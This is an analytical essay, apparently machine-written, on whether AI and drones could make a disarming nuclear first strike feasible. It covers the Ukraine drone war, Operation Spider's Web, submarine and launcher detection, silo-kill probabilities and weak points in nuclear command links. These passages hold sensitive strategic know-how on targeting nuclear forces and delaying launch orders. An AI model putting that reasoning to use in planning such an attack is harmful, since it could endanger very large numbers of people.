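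An army could escape this trap if it had much better drones than its enemy for long enough, but each side has countered the other's improvements quickly. When jamming cut radio links, both sides began to control drones through fibre-optic cable, which jamming doesn't affect. The drone unwinds the cable as it flies, and Forces News' *Drone kills* describes a spool holding 50 km of it. Ukraine hangs nets over its supply roads to catch approaching drones. By October 2025 both sides were also working on AI guidance as another answer to jamming, according to War Room (2025), the online journal of the US Army War College.

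Each side also copies the other. CSIS found that an enemy can reproduce drone hardware within weeks, though encryption makes the AI software much harder to copy. Russia has also copied Ukraine's organisation by creating a separate drone force. Ukrainian intelligence estimated its size at 80,000 soldiers in early 2026 and expected it to double during the year.

The contest over long-range attack drones shows how briefly an advantage can last. Ukraine built cheap interceptor drones to stop the propeller-driven drones that Russia sends against its cities, and by September 2026 its air force claimed to stop more than 90 per cent of them. But Russia was already switching to faster jet-powered models. *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) reports that jets made up 70 per cent of the 96 strike drones in one attack on 28 August. According to *Ukraine’s jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria,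 2026), Ukraine was shooting down only 55 per cent of the jets by late September, and Russia planned to spend $12 billion on jet drones and similar weapons in 2027.

Ukraine came closest to breaking the deadlock when it attacked supplies instead of trenches. In the summer of 2026 it sometimes launched more than 50 mid-range drones a day at Russian supply lines in occupied territory. According to Ukrainian sources cited by TechRadar, fuel deliveries by road fell by 60 per cent. An army without fuel eventually has to retreat, so this campaign might have achieved more than killing soldiers at the front. But the drones depended on a satellite service that Ukraine did not control.

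### Losing the satellite link

A satellite terminal lets an operator control a drone far beyond the reach of ordinary radio. Ukrainian forces use SpaceX's Starlink and its military version, Starshield, which share much of their technology, according to The Indian Express' *How Starlink, Starshield pause exposed Ukraine’s drone warfare vulnerability* (2026). The Ukrainian and Russian armies both lost some of this satellite service in 2026.

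Russia lost its smuggled Starlink terminals in February, and its command of its troops suffered. The effect on the fighting is less certain. The Insider's *No connection* (2026) reports that the Ukrainian general staff recorded 338 clashes on 1 February and no more than 200 on any day from 2 to 8 February. However, 1 February was unusually violent, since the average for January and February was about 180 clashes a day. The number of clashes had also fallen before the mass disconnection, which Kyiv Independent's *Starlink ‘catastrophe’ for Russia as Musk shuts down access across front line* dates to 5 February. Some Ukrainian commanders told the newspaper that Russian assaults had slowed, and others had noticed no change.

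Ukraine then retook more than 200 square kilometres in less than a week, though The Insider also gives a more cautious count of 49. NATO officials credited the Starlink cut-off, but Ukraine had also moved large forces into the area. Ukrainian troops estimated that Russia had recovered about 60 per cent of its earlier coordination by March, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Russia's battlefield coordination collapses without Starlink, then Ukraine seizes a rare opening*, which retells Wall Street Journal reporting. The cut-off therefore seems to have created a real but brief opportunity, which Ukraine had troops ready to use.

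In October Ukraine had the same problem. Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026) reports that on 14 October Ukrainian drones began losing their Starshield connection above 160 km/h, and that the threshold fell to between 60 and 80 km/h the next day before rising again. Full service returned on 24 October, but on 12 November Zelensky said the limit was back. By late November it reportedly applied only over Russian-occupied territory. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, and the American government each denied ordering it.

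The limit did the most harm to mid-range strike drones, which fly at about twice that speed, and to the interceptors that chase jets. Digi24's *Starlink se confruntă din nou cu restricții în Ucraina* (2026) quotes a statement by Zelensky that some Russian strikes had got through because interceptors were too slow. Ground terminals and FPV drones on radio links kept working. NV's *Starlink restrictions won't affect Ukraine's ability to strike targets in Russia* (2026) explains that the limit could not affect Ukrainian strikes inside Russia, because Ukraine has no access to either service there. Russia's small gain in November shows that the front did not collapse.

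Ukraine has looked for substitutes, including an Israeli satellite service and a new drone that flies just below the speed limit. More autonomy would also help, since a drone that can find its own target needs no link for the attack itself. Its operators would still want a link to redirect it, call it off or learn what it hit.

### Operation Spider's Web

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked bomber bases deep inside Russia with 117 FPV drones. It had smuggled the drones into the country and hidden them in wooden cabins on trucks. The cabin roofs opened by remote control once the trucks were near the bases. Ukrainian authorities said the preparations took 18 months, according to PISM, a Polish research institute. UNITED24 Media's *Satellite Images Confirm 13 Russian Strategic Bombers Destroyed* lists five target airfields: Belaya, Olenya, Dyagilevo, Ivanovo-Severny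 and Voskresensk.

The SBU claimed to have destroyed 41 aircraft at four bases and put the damage at more than $7 billion, according to CBS News' *Aftermath of Ukraine drone strike on Russian bombers seen in satellite photos* (2025). That would be about a third of Russia's strategic fleet, which numbered around 120 before the war. The defence-intelligence company Janes compared video of the attack with satellite images and counted 12 aircraft destroyed: seven Tu-95MS bombers, four Tu-22M3 bombers and a transport plane. It found two more bombers damaged and eight aircraft possibly damaged. bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine’s Operation Spiderweb destroyed fewer Russian bombers than claimed* reports similar figures from American officials, who said about 20 aircraft were hit and 10 or 11 of them destroyed.

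Eleven bombers are about 9 per cent of the pre-war fleet, which is still a remarkable result for small drones. It took about ten drones to destroy each aircraft. Russia no longer builds either type of bomber, so it cannot easily replace them. Distance alone no longer protected a base thousands of kilometres from the border. Hardened shelters may not protect bombers either. Militarnyi's *Satellite Images Confirm Four More Tu-22M3 Bombers Destroyed at Belaya Air Base* reports one analyst's reading of radar images, in which three of the destroyed bombers had been inside such shelters. That is a single reading, but every country that keeps nuclear bombers at known airfields has reason to take it seriously.

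The attack did not come close to disarming Russia. Most of the bombers survived, and so did the missiles in silos, on mobile launchers and in submarines. An FPV drone carries at most a few kilograms of explosive, which might set fire to a fuelled aircraft but would not break the concrete and steel lid of a silo. Russia could still retaliate, so the operation fails the first test for a decisive weapon.

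It also shows how badly an attacker can misjudge the result. The SBU claimed more than three times as many aircraft as Janes could confirm destroyed. This made little difference to Ukraine, which was not trying to disarm Russia in a single strike. A state that overestimated how many nuclear missiles it had destroyed might discover its mistake only when the surviving missiles were launched.

### What more autonomy could change

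Neither Russia nor Ukraine has fully autonomous weapons in large numbers, so their war is limited evidence of what such weapons could do. The number of pilots still limits how many drones can attack at once. If each drone needs a person to fly it, an army with a million drones but a few thousand pilots on duty can use only a few thousand at a time. A small crew could launch hundreds of drones that find their own targets. A country with few soldiers, or a government unwilling to lose any, could then fight on a scale that now requires a large army.

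Coordination could matter even more than numbers. Suppose an air base has 20 interceptor crews, and each can stop one drone every five minutes. Over a ten-hour night, the crews could stop up to 2,400 drones if they arrived at a steady rate. But if 300 arrived within the same five minutes, the crews would stop 20 and 280 would get through. Human pilots would find it hard to time such an attack from many directions, whereas software might do it routinely. Machines could also react faster, because a swarm could share a target's position within seconds. After Russia lost Starlink, its drones once hit a house where Ukrainian soldiers were hiding, but its commanders could not pass on the position quickly enough for an immediate second attack.

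An attacker could also hide thousands of autonomous drones in shipping containers near air bases, power stations and command posts, and release them all in the same minute. Spider's Web showed that the method works with about a hundred drones. If a state could do it everywhere at once, its enemy would have no time for the quick countermeasures that have kept the war in Ukraine deadlocked.

However, larger numbers would not remove the physical limits on each drone. Extra fuel or batteries leave less room for explosive, so a small drone can't have both a long range and a heavy warhead. The larger drones that can fly far are easier to shoot down. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* describes a study which found that only about 10 per cent of Ukrainian strike drones reach well-defended targets in Russia. If each drone's chance were independent,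 an attacker would have to send 29 for a 95 per cent chance that at least one arrived. A coordinated attack might do better, but the targets that matter most in a war between major powers are likely to be the best defended.

Hidden drones need electricity because their batteries lose charge over time and weaken in cold weather. The attacker must keep thousands of containers powered and hidden, perhaps for years, and the discovery of one could lead the victim to search for the rest. The drones in a swarm also have to exchange messages, which an enemy can jam. If they cannot communicate, many may attack the same target while other targets survive. Ukrainian specialists interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* expect to need human operators for some time, partly because a drone that makes an error on a long flight could attack civilians or its own side.

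Defenders can automate too. The Octopus-100, an interceptor that Britain and Ukraine agreed to produce together, already uses image recognition to steer itself in the last part of its flight. If the air base in the example had 300 automatic interceptors ready to launch together, the attacker would lose most of the advantage of arriving all at once. So autonomy probably gives the first side to field it a temporary advantage. That could be enough to win a campaign, particularly against an unprepared enemy, but a major power would have to be caught very badly off guard to lose its ability to retaliate.

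### A war over Taiwan

A Chinese invasion of Taiwan would differ from the war in Ukraine mainly because the attacker would have to cross the sea. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 km wide at its narrowest. FPV drones controlled by radio or fibre-optic cable could not cross it, but mid-range drones, which can fly up to 200 km, could.

For *The First Battle of the Next War* (CSIS, 2023), Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham ran a war game 24 times in which China tried to land an army on Taiwan in 2026. The game left out nuclear weapons. In most runs the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion, but they lost dozens of ships, hundreds of aircraft and tens of thousands of troops. China won when Taiwan fought alone. The results also suggested that allies could not supply Taiwan during the fighting as they have supplied Ukraine, so Taiwan would have to start the war with what it needed.

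Missiles, submarines and aircraft did most of the fighting in the game, so it does not measure what swarms would do. But the game does show which target matters, the fleet that carries and supplies the Chinese army. Drones could help destroy that fleet. Ukraine's explosive sea drones helped drive the Russian fleet from its main base in Crimea, and Horowitz and colleagues report that the fleet later came under attack in Novorossiysk too. In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, told the Washington Post that he wanted to turn the strait into an "unmanned hellscape" to give other forces about a month to arrive.

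Suppose the fleet's defences stop 90 per cent of incoming drones, as at the well-defended Russian sites, and ten hits disable a transport ship. The defender would need about 100 drones per ship, or 10,000 for a fleet of 100. At $10,000 each, a little more than the Hornet costs to produce, the drones would cost $100 million, much less than a single warship. The assumption of ten hits is doubtful because small warheads may wreck a ship's radar and bridge without stopping it. The drones would also have to find moving ships through heavy jamming.

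China, too, could use drones to search for Taiwanese missile launchers and exhaust the island's air defences before a landing. It would probably have many more of them. The United States makes about 100,000 combat drones a year, according to a Bloomberg figure that Euromaidan Press cites, or about a fortieth of what Ukraine made in 2025. By June 2026, manufacturers had shipped fewer than 3,000 of the 22,320 drones the Pentagon had ordered through its programme to expand production.

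China does not publish a comparable figure for its military drones, so the evidence about its output is indirect. Chinese companies dominate the world market for commercial drones. Nearly all Ukrainian drones relied on Chinese parts in the first year of the war, and about 38 per cent still did in 2025, as Horowitz and colleagues report. Ukraine increased its drone production fivefold in two years while under bombardment, and China has a far larger industry to convert. In a long war, China could probably outproduce the United States in small drones by a wide margin and cut off parts that American manufacturers need.

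Even with higher output, China would still have to land soldiers on Taiwan and supply them by ship, and those ships would be exposed to drones much as trucks are on Ukrainian roads. Cheap drones therefore seem likely to help Taiwan more than China, provided enough are on the island before the war begins. Even if they sank the whole invasion fleet, China would still have its nuclear weapons and the shipyards to build another fleet.

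## Could a nuclear arsenal be found and destroyed before it is used?

A disarming first strike would succeed only if the attacker found and destroyed almost every enemy nuclear weapon before anyone could fire it. Missiles in concrete silos are easy to find but hard to destroy. With submarines, the main difficulty is finding them, since they are easy to destroy once located.

### Where the weapons are

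In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the SIPRI yearbook, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate the three largest arsenals as of January 2026. "Deployed" warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces.

| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable warheads | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 |
| Deployed warheads | 1,770 | 1,796 | perhaps 34 |
| Launchers for intercontinental missiles | 400 silos | 324 silos and trucks | 343 silos, 132 trucks |
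| Missile submarines | 14 | 13 | 6 |
| Nuclear bombers | 65 | 60 | 20 |

These numbers have become less certain. The last treaty requiring the United States and Russia to exchange data about their arsenals expired in February 2026, and the count of Russian bombers is especially doubtful after the losses of 2025, the year of Operation Spider's Web. China also has about 100 shorter-range launchers with a nuclear role. The American defence department said in 2025 that China had loaded more than 100 missiles into its three new silo fields. Some of the silos may still be empty, but an attacker that didn't know which ones would have to hit them all.

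Pimpale thinks the best moment for a disarming strike would be a quiet day in peacetime. Russia and China normally keep their mobile launchers in garrisons, their bombers at known airfields, and many of their submarines in port. China also stores most of its warheads away from its missiles. These are all fixed targets, so the attacker would only have to search for the submarines at sea.

Missing one submarine would be far more serious against some countries than others. Based on Kristensen and Korda's figures, an American missile submarine normally carries 80 to 100 warheads, a Russian one about 64 and a Chinese one 12. The United States usually has eight or nine at sea, so a perfect strike on everything ashore would still leave it with at least 640 warheads. The same strike on China would leave it with little more than the warheads on whatever submarines were on patrol. An attack on the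 United States might also bring in allies such as Britain, which always has one submarine at sea with about 40 warheads.

### Finding submarines

Seawater blocks radar and radio almost completely, so navies mainly search for submarines with sound. Passive sonar listens for a submarine's machinery and propeller and must distinguish them from the background noise of the sea. This is getting harder because submarines are becoming quieter and increased shipping is making the sea noisier. Better microphones do not help once a submarine is quieter than the water around it, but software can help by picking a faint, regular pattern out of the noise. Sanchez's *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* considered AI, quantum sensors, satellites and advanced acoustics, and found that only AI processing of passive sonar offered a real, though gradual, improvement.

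Active sonar sends out a pulse and picks up the echo, so it can detect even a silent submarine. But it reveals the searching ship's position, and Pimpale puts its range at only 50 to 100 km. At 100 km, one ship covers about 31,000 square kilometres. Covering ten million square miles (about 26 million square kilometres) of open ocean would take more than 800 ships, and American submarines have more room than that to hide in. The Yellow Sea, which China uses for its submarines, is only about 400,000 square kilometres, so in theory 13 ships could cover it, although shallow water would shorten the sonar's range and the Chinese navy would be close by. As Cote (2019) argues, whether submarines are getting harder to hide depends on whose they are, who is hunting them and where.

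Satellites could search a whole ocean for submarines without a starting location. Synthetic aperture radar combines the echoes a satellite receives along its path into a detailed picture, and it works at night and through cloud. It may detect the faint wake that a moving submarine leaves on the surface, although the radar cannot penetrate the water to detect the submarine itself. The wake is weaker when the submarine goes deeper or slower, and sea ice hides it entirely.

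Lidar uses laser light instead. Some of the light passes through the water, and a reflection that returns too early reveals an object. This works even if the submarine is stationary, but only down to about 200 metres. Pimpale reports that China is developing a system meant to reach 500. Clouds and ice block the light, so an attacker would have to wait for good weather over every patrol area at once. If four areas are each clear one day in four, independently, all four are clear on only one day in 256.

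An attacker may spot a submarine briefly by satellite and then lose it, so it would need underwater drones to follow the submarine. Small drones have little room for batteries, and diesel engines are noisy. A small hull also puts the sensors close to the drone's motor, which makes it harder to hear anything else. Drones could carry magnetic sensors, since a submarine's steel disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, but the disturbance weakens with the cube of distance. Detecting a submarine at 6 km instead of 300 metres requires a sensor 8,000 times as sensitive. The submarine can also lead the drones past friendly ships or listening posts that will detect them.

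A submarine is very vulnerable once it is found. According to Pimpale, a one-megaton nuclear depth charge can destroy one from 2.25 miles (3.6 km) away. A submarine moving at 20 km/h travels 3.3 km in ten minutes, so an attacker may be able to destroy it using a position that is several minutes old.

### The Cold War precedent

American forces have tracked an enemy's missile submarines before. In the 1960s and 1970s, Soviet submarine-launched missiles had such short ranges that the submarines had to approach the American coast. Most passed through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where the United States had laid lines of underwater microphones. Sound can travel hundreds of miles in a layer of deep water, so the microphones gave a submarine's rough position. Aircraft and attack submarines then closed in.

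When longer-range missiles let the Soviet navy stay near home in the 1980s, the Americans towed microphones behind ships and tapped Soviet naval cables. A commander of the US Pacific Fleet later said that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were".

Austin Long and Brendan Green, who studied this campaign, concluded that the Soviet Union was slow to adapt and that the US Navy had an advantage for a time. Sam Winter-Levy, who described their work to 80,000 Hours, added that the advantage was never large enough for a disarming strike. His reading is fairer than one based on the admiral's remark alone, because following the submarines in one ocean is much easier than destroying all of them, and every missile on land, in a single hour. Still, the episode shows that a submarine force can become vulnerable for years.

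The advantage did not last. In 2018 a retired American naval intelligence officer said the United States could not be confident of finding China's submarines at the start of a crisis, and Chinese submarines are noisier than Russia's.

### Will submarines stay hidden?

Pimpale accepts that no country can find all of another's submarines today and that none of these methods would be enough alone. He argues that AI could combine them, because most of the missing work is in software, which AI is good at. This work includes cleaning up signals, merging data from different sensors and steering underwater drones. He estimates that a state with a large enough lead could build the whole system in two to four years. The defender would need at least five to seven years to design and build a new class of submarine, even with very advanced AI.

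Stefanick (2025) worked through the likely moves and countermoves and reached the opposite conclusion. According to Winter-Levy's summary, he found that missile submarines should remain a reliable second-strike force for at least the next 20 years. Both hunters and hiders will get better tools, but the hiders will gain more. Russia and China, for example, could use underwater sensors to protect the waters where their submarines patrol. Any submarine can also be hidden among decoys, which may be as simple as a loudspeaker playing recorded submarine noise.

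Pimpale says Stefanick may well be right if both sides advance together, but doubts they will. Pimpale and Stefanick disagree mainly about this, and evidence about today's sensors cannot settle it. Sanchez sees no meaningful threat in the near term to submarines that are hard to find now, which leaves open whether they will be threatened in the mid-2030s. *Transparent Oceans?* (2020), which looks as far as the 2050s, describes the task of avoiding detection in its subtitle as one that "may be insuperable".

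Stefanick's view seems more likely to be right about American submarines. An AI that writes perfect software still needs data from sensors throughout the ocean, and Pimpale names mass production of such systems as his biggest uncertainty. His case is stronger against a small fleet that patrols shallow seas near home, such as China's. He also mentions that most of these limits could be avoided by detecting neutrinos, particles that a submarine's reactor gives off and that nothing can block. Nobody knows whether a detector small enough to be useful is physically possible.

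### Finding launchers on the road

A mobile launcher is a truck, so it is much easier to see than a submarine. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) already described a growing ability to attack such launchers. The United States has none, so China would not have to find any in an attack on America. The United States would have to search for an enemy's launchers only if they had left their garrisons, as they would in a crisis.

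To destroy a mobile launcher, the attacker must know where it will be when the warhead arrives. According to Pimpale, radar satellites now pass over a given region about every 30 minutes. Suppose a launcher drives at 60 km/h and the attacking missile takes ten minutes to arrive. If the last picture is 30 minutes old when the missile takes off, the launcher could be anywhere within 40 km of where it was seen, an area of about 5,000 square kilometres. If one warhead destroys any launcher within 3 km, covering that area takes about 178 warheads. With continuous coverage, the launcher can move unseen only during the missile's ten-minute flight, so the area shrinks to about 314 square kilometres and covering it takes about 11 warheads.

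Even 11 warheads per launcher would be too many, because destroying China's 132 intercontinental launchers would then take 1,452 warheads, more than the roughly 1,370 that the United States has deployed on all its missiles. The calculation exaggerates the problem, since trucks follow roads and some would be parked. It still shows why the attacker would want warheads that can change course in flight as well as more satellites.

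Someone also has to recognise the launcher in the pictures, and there are far more pictures than human analysts can examine. AI suits this task. China shows its launchers in parades, so there are plenty of photographs to train on, and Winter-Levy points out that the launchers' speed and weight are also known. But lorries far outnumber launchers. If the software examines a million lorries and mistakes one in a thousand for a launcher, it produces 1,000 false alarms alongside at most 132 real launchers. Tracing each suspect vehicle back to a military garrison would remove many of the false alarms, provided the satellites never lost sight of it.

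Thomas MacDonald, a researcher now at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, described in 2025 how defenders could respond. Launchers can shelter whenever a satellite passes, or patrol mountain valleys that radar covers poorly because it views the ground from the side. Crews can cover a road with metal netting, which blocks radar just as the mesh in a microwave oven's door blocks microwaves. With nine convincing decoy trucks for each launcher, the attacker would need ten times as many warheads. In a crisis, the defender could also shoot down satellites.

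Most of this is cheap, and Pimpale agrees that a defender could do it within months. He describes how the contest might continue from there. Ordinary cameras can see through the netting from directly above, so the defender adds opaque cloth. The attacker then uses lasers to detect leaking exhaust, and the defender seals the tunnel or switches to electric trucks. By then the launchers are confined to a costly set of fixed tunnels and have lost much of the benefit of mobility. Pimpale counts this as a gain for the attacker but concedes that many launchers would probably survive. A few hundred miles of covered road could therefore preserve a country's ability to retaliate against a rival with much better AI.

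### Destroying silos

Silos do not move, and any country with spy satellites knows where they are. Their protection is concrete and steel, so the attacker needs accuracy. Engineers measure accuracy by the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle around the target within which half the warheads land. If a warhead destroys the silo whenever it lands within a distance R, and the misses scatter evenly in all directions in the usual bell-shaped way, then:

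chance of destroying the silo = 1 − 0.5^((R ÷ CEP)²)

A warhead that can destroy a silo from up to 100 metres away has a 50 per cent chance of doing so if its circular error probable (CEP), the radius around the target within which half of such warheads land, is also 100 metres. Cutting the CEP to 50 metres raises the chance to 94 per cent, and cutting it to 25 metres makes destruction practically certain. Accuracy matters much more than the number of warheads, since two warheads with a CEP of 100 metres give only a 75 per cent chance. A secret American study concluded in 1983 that, on generous assumptions, a new and very accurate type of missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos.

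Better accuracy also allows smaller warheads. The American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press noted in 2017 that many countries had short- and medium-range missiles with a CEP of about 50 metres, although no intercontinental missile was that accurate. A 5-kiloton warhead could destroy a hardened silo with a CEP of 50 metres, and 0.3 kilotons would be enough with a CEP of 10 to 15 metres. The warheads on America's land-based missiles have yields of 300 kilotons or more.

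Attacking silos with large warheads kills so many people because the warheads must explode at ground level, which throws up radioactive dust. Pimpale cites a 1986 study that estimated an attack on American silos with 500-kiloton warheads would kill up to 200,000 people through the blasts and between 2.2 and 14.9 million through fallout.

The formula accounts only for accuracy. If one missile in ten breaks down on the way, sending one perfectly accurate missile at each silo still destroys only 90 per cent of them. Sending two at each silo raises that to 99 per cent if breakdowns are independent, but doubles the size of the attack. Lieber and Press's 2006 plan for a surprise attack on Russia assigned 2,890 warheads to 799 aim points. The United States now has only 1,770 warheads deployed, so it would have to bring many more out of storage, which Russia might notice, or rely on better accuracy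 to manage with fewer.

### Ten minutes or thirty

Striking silos achieves little if their missiles have launched before the attacker's warheads arrive. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. Infrared satellites can detect the heat of a launch almost at once. According to Kristensen and Korda, the American defence department reports that China's satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds and that an alert reaches a command centre within three to four minutes. Radar then confirms it. That leaves about 26 minutes to decide, send the order and launch.

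Submarines close to the coast could greatly shorten this time. If they fire their missiles on a low, flat path, coastal targets have less than five minutes. Pimpale gives ten minutes for the most distant inland targets, which he places 3,000 km away, but in his later article he says such missiles cover only 2,000 km in that time. At that slower speed, a target 3,000 km away has 15 minutes, roughly the minimum he thinks leaders need to understand the attack and order a response. At the faster speed, leaders would have only about six minutes left after the alert.

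An attack on the scale of the plan for Russia would need land-based missiles as well as submarine missiles, and the land-based ones take 20 minutes longer to arrive. If both are launched at the same time, any silo targeted by the land-based missiles has 20 minutes to fire after the first explosions. If the land-based missiles are to land only five minutes after the first explosions, they must launch 15 minutes before the submarines fire, and the enemy's satellites would see them. The attacker could use bombers and cruise missiles instead, or try to delay the response by jamming communications or killing leaders. China would be easier to attack in this respect, because American submarines could supply the 686 warheads needed to aim two at each of its 343 silos, if nearly all of the submarines at sea were within range.

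A government may also choose not to launch on warning, because sensors make mistakes. In 1980 President Carter's national security adviser received a call about hundreds of incoming Soviet missiles, and he was a minute away from waking the president when he learned from a second call that the alarm was false. An American official said in 1997 that the policy was to confirm actual explosions before retaliating. But Russia's 2024 doctrine allows a nuclear response to reliable information about a massive attack crossing the border, and China appears to be building the same option. An attacker can't know whether a frightened leader will launch on warning, and American policy in the 1980s deliberately left Soviet planners in doubt.

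### Why 99 per cent is not enough

Suppose an attacker must destroy 300 weapons and has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average, three would survive. The chance that none survives is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. An attacker willing to accept three surviving weapons would still face more than three about 35 per cent of the time.

To have a 95 per cent chance of destroying every weapon, the attacker needs a success rate of about 99.98 per cent against each one. Testing could hardly establish such a rate, because 95 per cent confidence in it would require about 17,500 realistic trials without a failure.

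In practice, failures would not be independent. A software error, an unexpected decoy or a leaked attack date could spoil the attack on many weapons at once. Suppose that 95 per cent of the time conditions are good and each weapon has a 99.9 per cent chance of being destroyed. In the other 5 per cent of cases, a shared problem lowers that chance to about 82 per cent for every weapon. On average, 99 per cent of the weapons are still destroyed and three survive. But the chance that none survives rises from 5 to about 70 per cent, and there is now a 5 per cent chance of a failure that leaves about 54 weapons intact.

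When failures tend to occur together, an attack is more likely to destroy every weapon, but a failed attack can leave many more intact. Estimates that assume each failure is independent therefore understate the attacker's chance of complete success. But if an attacker relies on one AI system to find every target, a single mistake by that system could cause it to miss many of them. The warheads on a submarine are a simple example of shared failure, because all 80 or more on an American ballistic missile submarine survive or are lost together.

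Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official who joined Winter-Levy in the 80,000 Hours interview, asked whether a president would believe an AI system that gave the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. A president probably should not, because nobody could have measured the system's error rate.

### Deception and the race to adapt

AI can also help the defender hide. Modern War Institute's examples include software that inserts fake images into a satellite feed and underwater drones that imitate the sound of a missile submarine. It quotes Edward Geist, a researcher who has written on AI and nuclear strategy, on a possible "deception-dominant world" in which attackers cannot trust their sensors. Geist thinks such a world would not fit Western ideas of stability, but that its consequences are far from obvious. A state that doubts its picture of the enemy's arsenal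 has less reason to attack, though it may spy more aggressively and build more weapons.

Deception favors the defender. The attacker has to be right about nearly every weapon, so the defender needs to mislead it about only a few. The defender also doesn't need to match the attacker's AI, because netting, loudspeakers and dummy trucks work without AI. Lalwani and Winter-Levy base much of their argument on deception, and they expect the two sides to keep countering each other's moves, as they long have.

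Their argument depends on the defender having time to respond. If AI progress were fast enough, one state might find a rival's submarines and launchers before the rival knew to hide them better. Lalwani accepts that a very fast takeoff "could really change the calculus". Pimpale therefore sees great value in secrecy. He suggests that a government could add radar functions to an ordinary communications network such as Starlink, whereas a fleet of lidar satellites would reveal its purpose because it would be useful mainly for finding submarines.

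How long such a window would last depends on what the defender has to change. Building a new submarine takes years, but covering roads takes months, and sending more submarines to sea or moving launchers out of their garrisons requires only an order and crews who are ready. A government can take those steps on suspicion, without knowing exactly what its rival has built. So the attacker would need the victim to notice nothing during two to four years of satellite launches and then during the months of preparation that Pimpale expects before the strike. Intelligence services have missed large developments before, but missing all of this for so long seems unlikely.

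China is the most exposed of the three because it keeps most of its warheads in storage and has few submarines, although it is changing both its alert practices and its forces. Russia has more weapons to find, and some of its submarines operate under ice. The United States is the hardest target, with hundreds of warheads in the open ocean at any time. Even in Pimpale's scenario for the mid-2030s, a first strike might leave a few dozen warheads on their way to the attacker's cities, and the plan works only if missile defences can stop them.

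## Could the weapons that survive a first strike be stopped?

An attacker that has missed a submarine or a few mobile launchers can try to block the order to fire before it reaches their crews, or to shoot the missiles down. Blocking the order would mostly gain time. Shooting down the missiles would take a much larger defence than any country has built, and the main dispute is whether AI could make such a defence cheap enough.

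### How a launch order reaches the weapons

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of sensors, command posts and links that leaders use to detect an attack and order a launch. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that the American version has more than 150 systems. They include early-warning satellites and radars, detectors for nuclear explosions, and fixed and mobile command posts.

A launch on warning depends on a chain of steps, from the first sensor alert to the crews firing the missiles. Pimpale points out that an attacker who breaks or sufficiently delays any of these steps can destroy many missiles in their silos. Governments know this, so they have several ways to send the order. His account mostly covers the United States, which has published more about its system than Russia or China.

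| Link | What it reaches | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Buried cable | Silos and other fixed sites | Satellites can reveal the route, and a warhead can cut it |
| High-frequency radio | Forces hundreds of miles away | Nuclear explosions disturb the layer of the atmosphere that reflects the signal |
| Military satellites | Command posts and forces on land | The United States has only 11 |
| Very-low-frequency radio | Submarines within tens of metres of the surface | Transmitters on land are easy targets |
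| Extremely-low-frequency radio (Russia and China only) | Deeper submarines | Too slow to carry an order, so it can only call the submarine up |

Submarines have the most fragile communication links. If an attack destroyed the American transmitters on land, aircraft trailing long antennas could replace them, but the United States stopped keeping such aircraft constantly in the air in 1991. The aircraft also transmit at only 200 kilowatts, compared with 1.8 megawatts on land, so an attacker could jam their signal. Pimpale concludes that an attacker could probably delay orders to submarines and could cut off mobile launchers by destroying satellites. Silos are harder to isolate, because burying another cable costs less than aiming another warhead at it.

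These weaknesses are of limited use to the attacker, because the weapons that are easiest to delay are those for which delay matters least. A missile in a silo must launch before the attacking warheads arrive, so a ten-minute delay can decide whether it survives. A submarine that receives no message today can still fire tomorrow, so delaying it matters less unless the attacker uses the extra time to find it.

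AI could help most with hacking. Winter-Levy called it the most plausible way for AI to weaken NC3, and also the most uncertain. Much of the NC3 software is old and almost certainly has flaws. Governments keep many of these systems disconnected from the internet, but Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, spread to disconnected computers.

However, the attacker cannot rehearse on the real target. An AI model that fails on a test range can try again, but a trial run against Russia's launch network might look to Russian officers like the start of a nuclear war. The attacker can practise on a copy, but the copy will be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of some of the world's best-guarded networks. The attacker also needs several intrusions to work within the same few minutes, because the defender's links use different frequencies and software. If it must cut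 four links and has a 90 per cent chance with each, independently, it cuts all four only about 66 per cent of the time. If the defender discovers one intrusion during a crisis, it may conclude that an attack is coming and raise its alert level.

### After the leaders are dead

A decapitation strike targets the people in the chain of command instead of the communication links between them. Pimpale considers it unrealistic to expect this to stop a major nuclear power from retaliating, since all three have plans for passing on launch authority. He guesses that the attacker would gain about ten minutes while the successors confirmed that the leaders were dead. No government has fully disclosed how its successors would check, so the delay could be much shorter or longer.

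In a crisis, the leaders may also be deep underground. Winter-Levy said some command bunkers are about 700 metres down, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. Pimpale calculates that a 9.6-megaton bomb that burrows before exploding could destroy even the deepest bunker he lists, but that is eight times as powerful as the bunker-busting bomb the United States designed and then cancelled. Existing designs for such bombs are so heavy that they need a bomber to carry them, and a bomber would struggle to reach a bunker far inland.

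Britain's missile submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister in case a nuclear attack kills everyone in charge. The commander opens it if he concludes that such an attack has destroyed the country, and it may tell him to retaliate. An attacker that destroyed London could therefore still face retaliation.

Russia has a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, which dates from the Cold War and is reportedly still active. Winter-Levy described it as designed to retaliate automatically if it determined that an attack had destroyed the leadership. According to Pimpale, it only transferred authority to officers in a bunker, who would decide whether to fire. He cites a retired Soviet general who said that the Soviet Union briefly considered full automation but thought the risk of an accidental war was too great. The general's testimony makes Pimpale's account more likely. In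 either account, Russia could still retaliate after losing Moscow.

Killing the leaders could even make retaliation more likely. Pimpale thinks that a president who had lost most of his weapons but few of his cities might rationally negotiate, because a weak retaliation would invite the destruction of the cities he had left. If the leaders were killed, the officers who replaced them would have just seen their capital destroyed and might be less willing to negotiate or surrender.

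### Three chances to hit a missile

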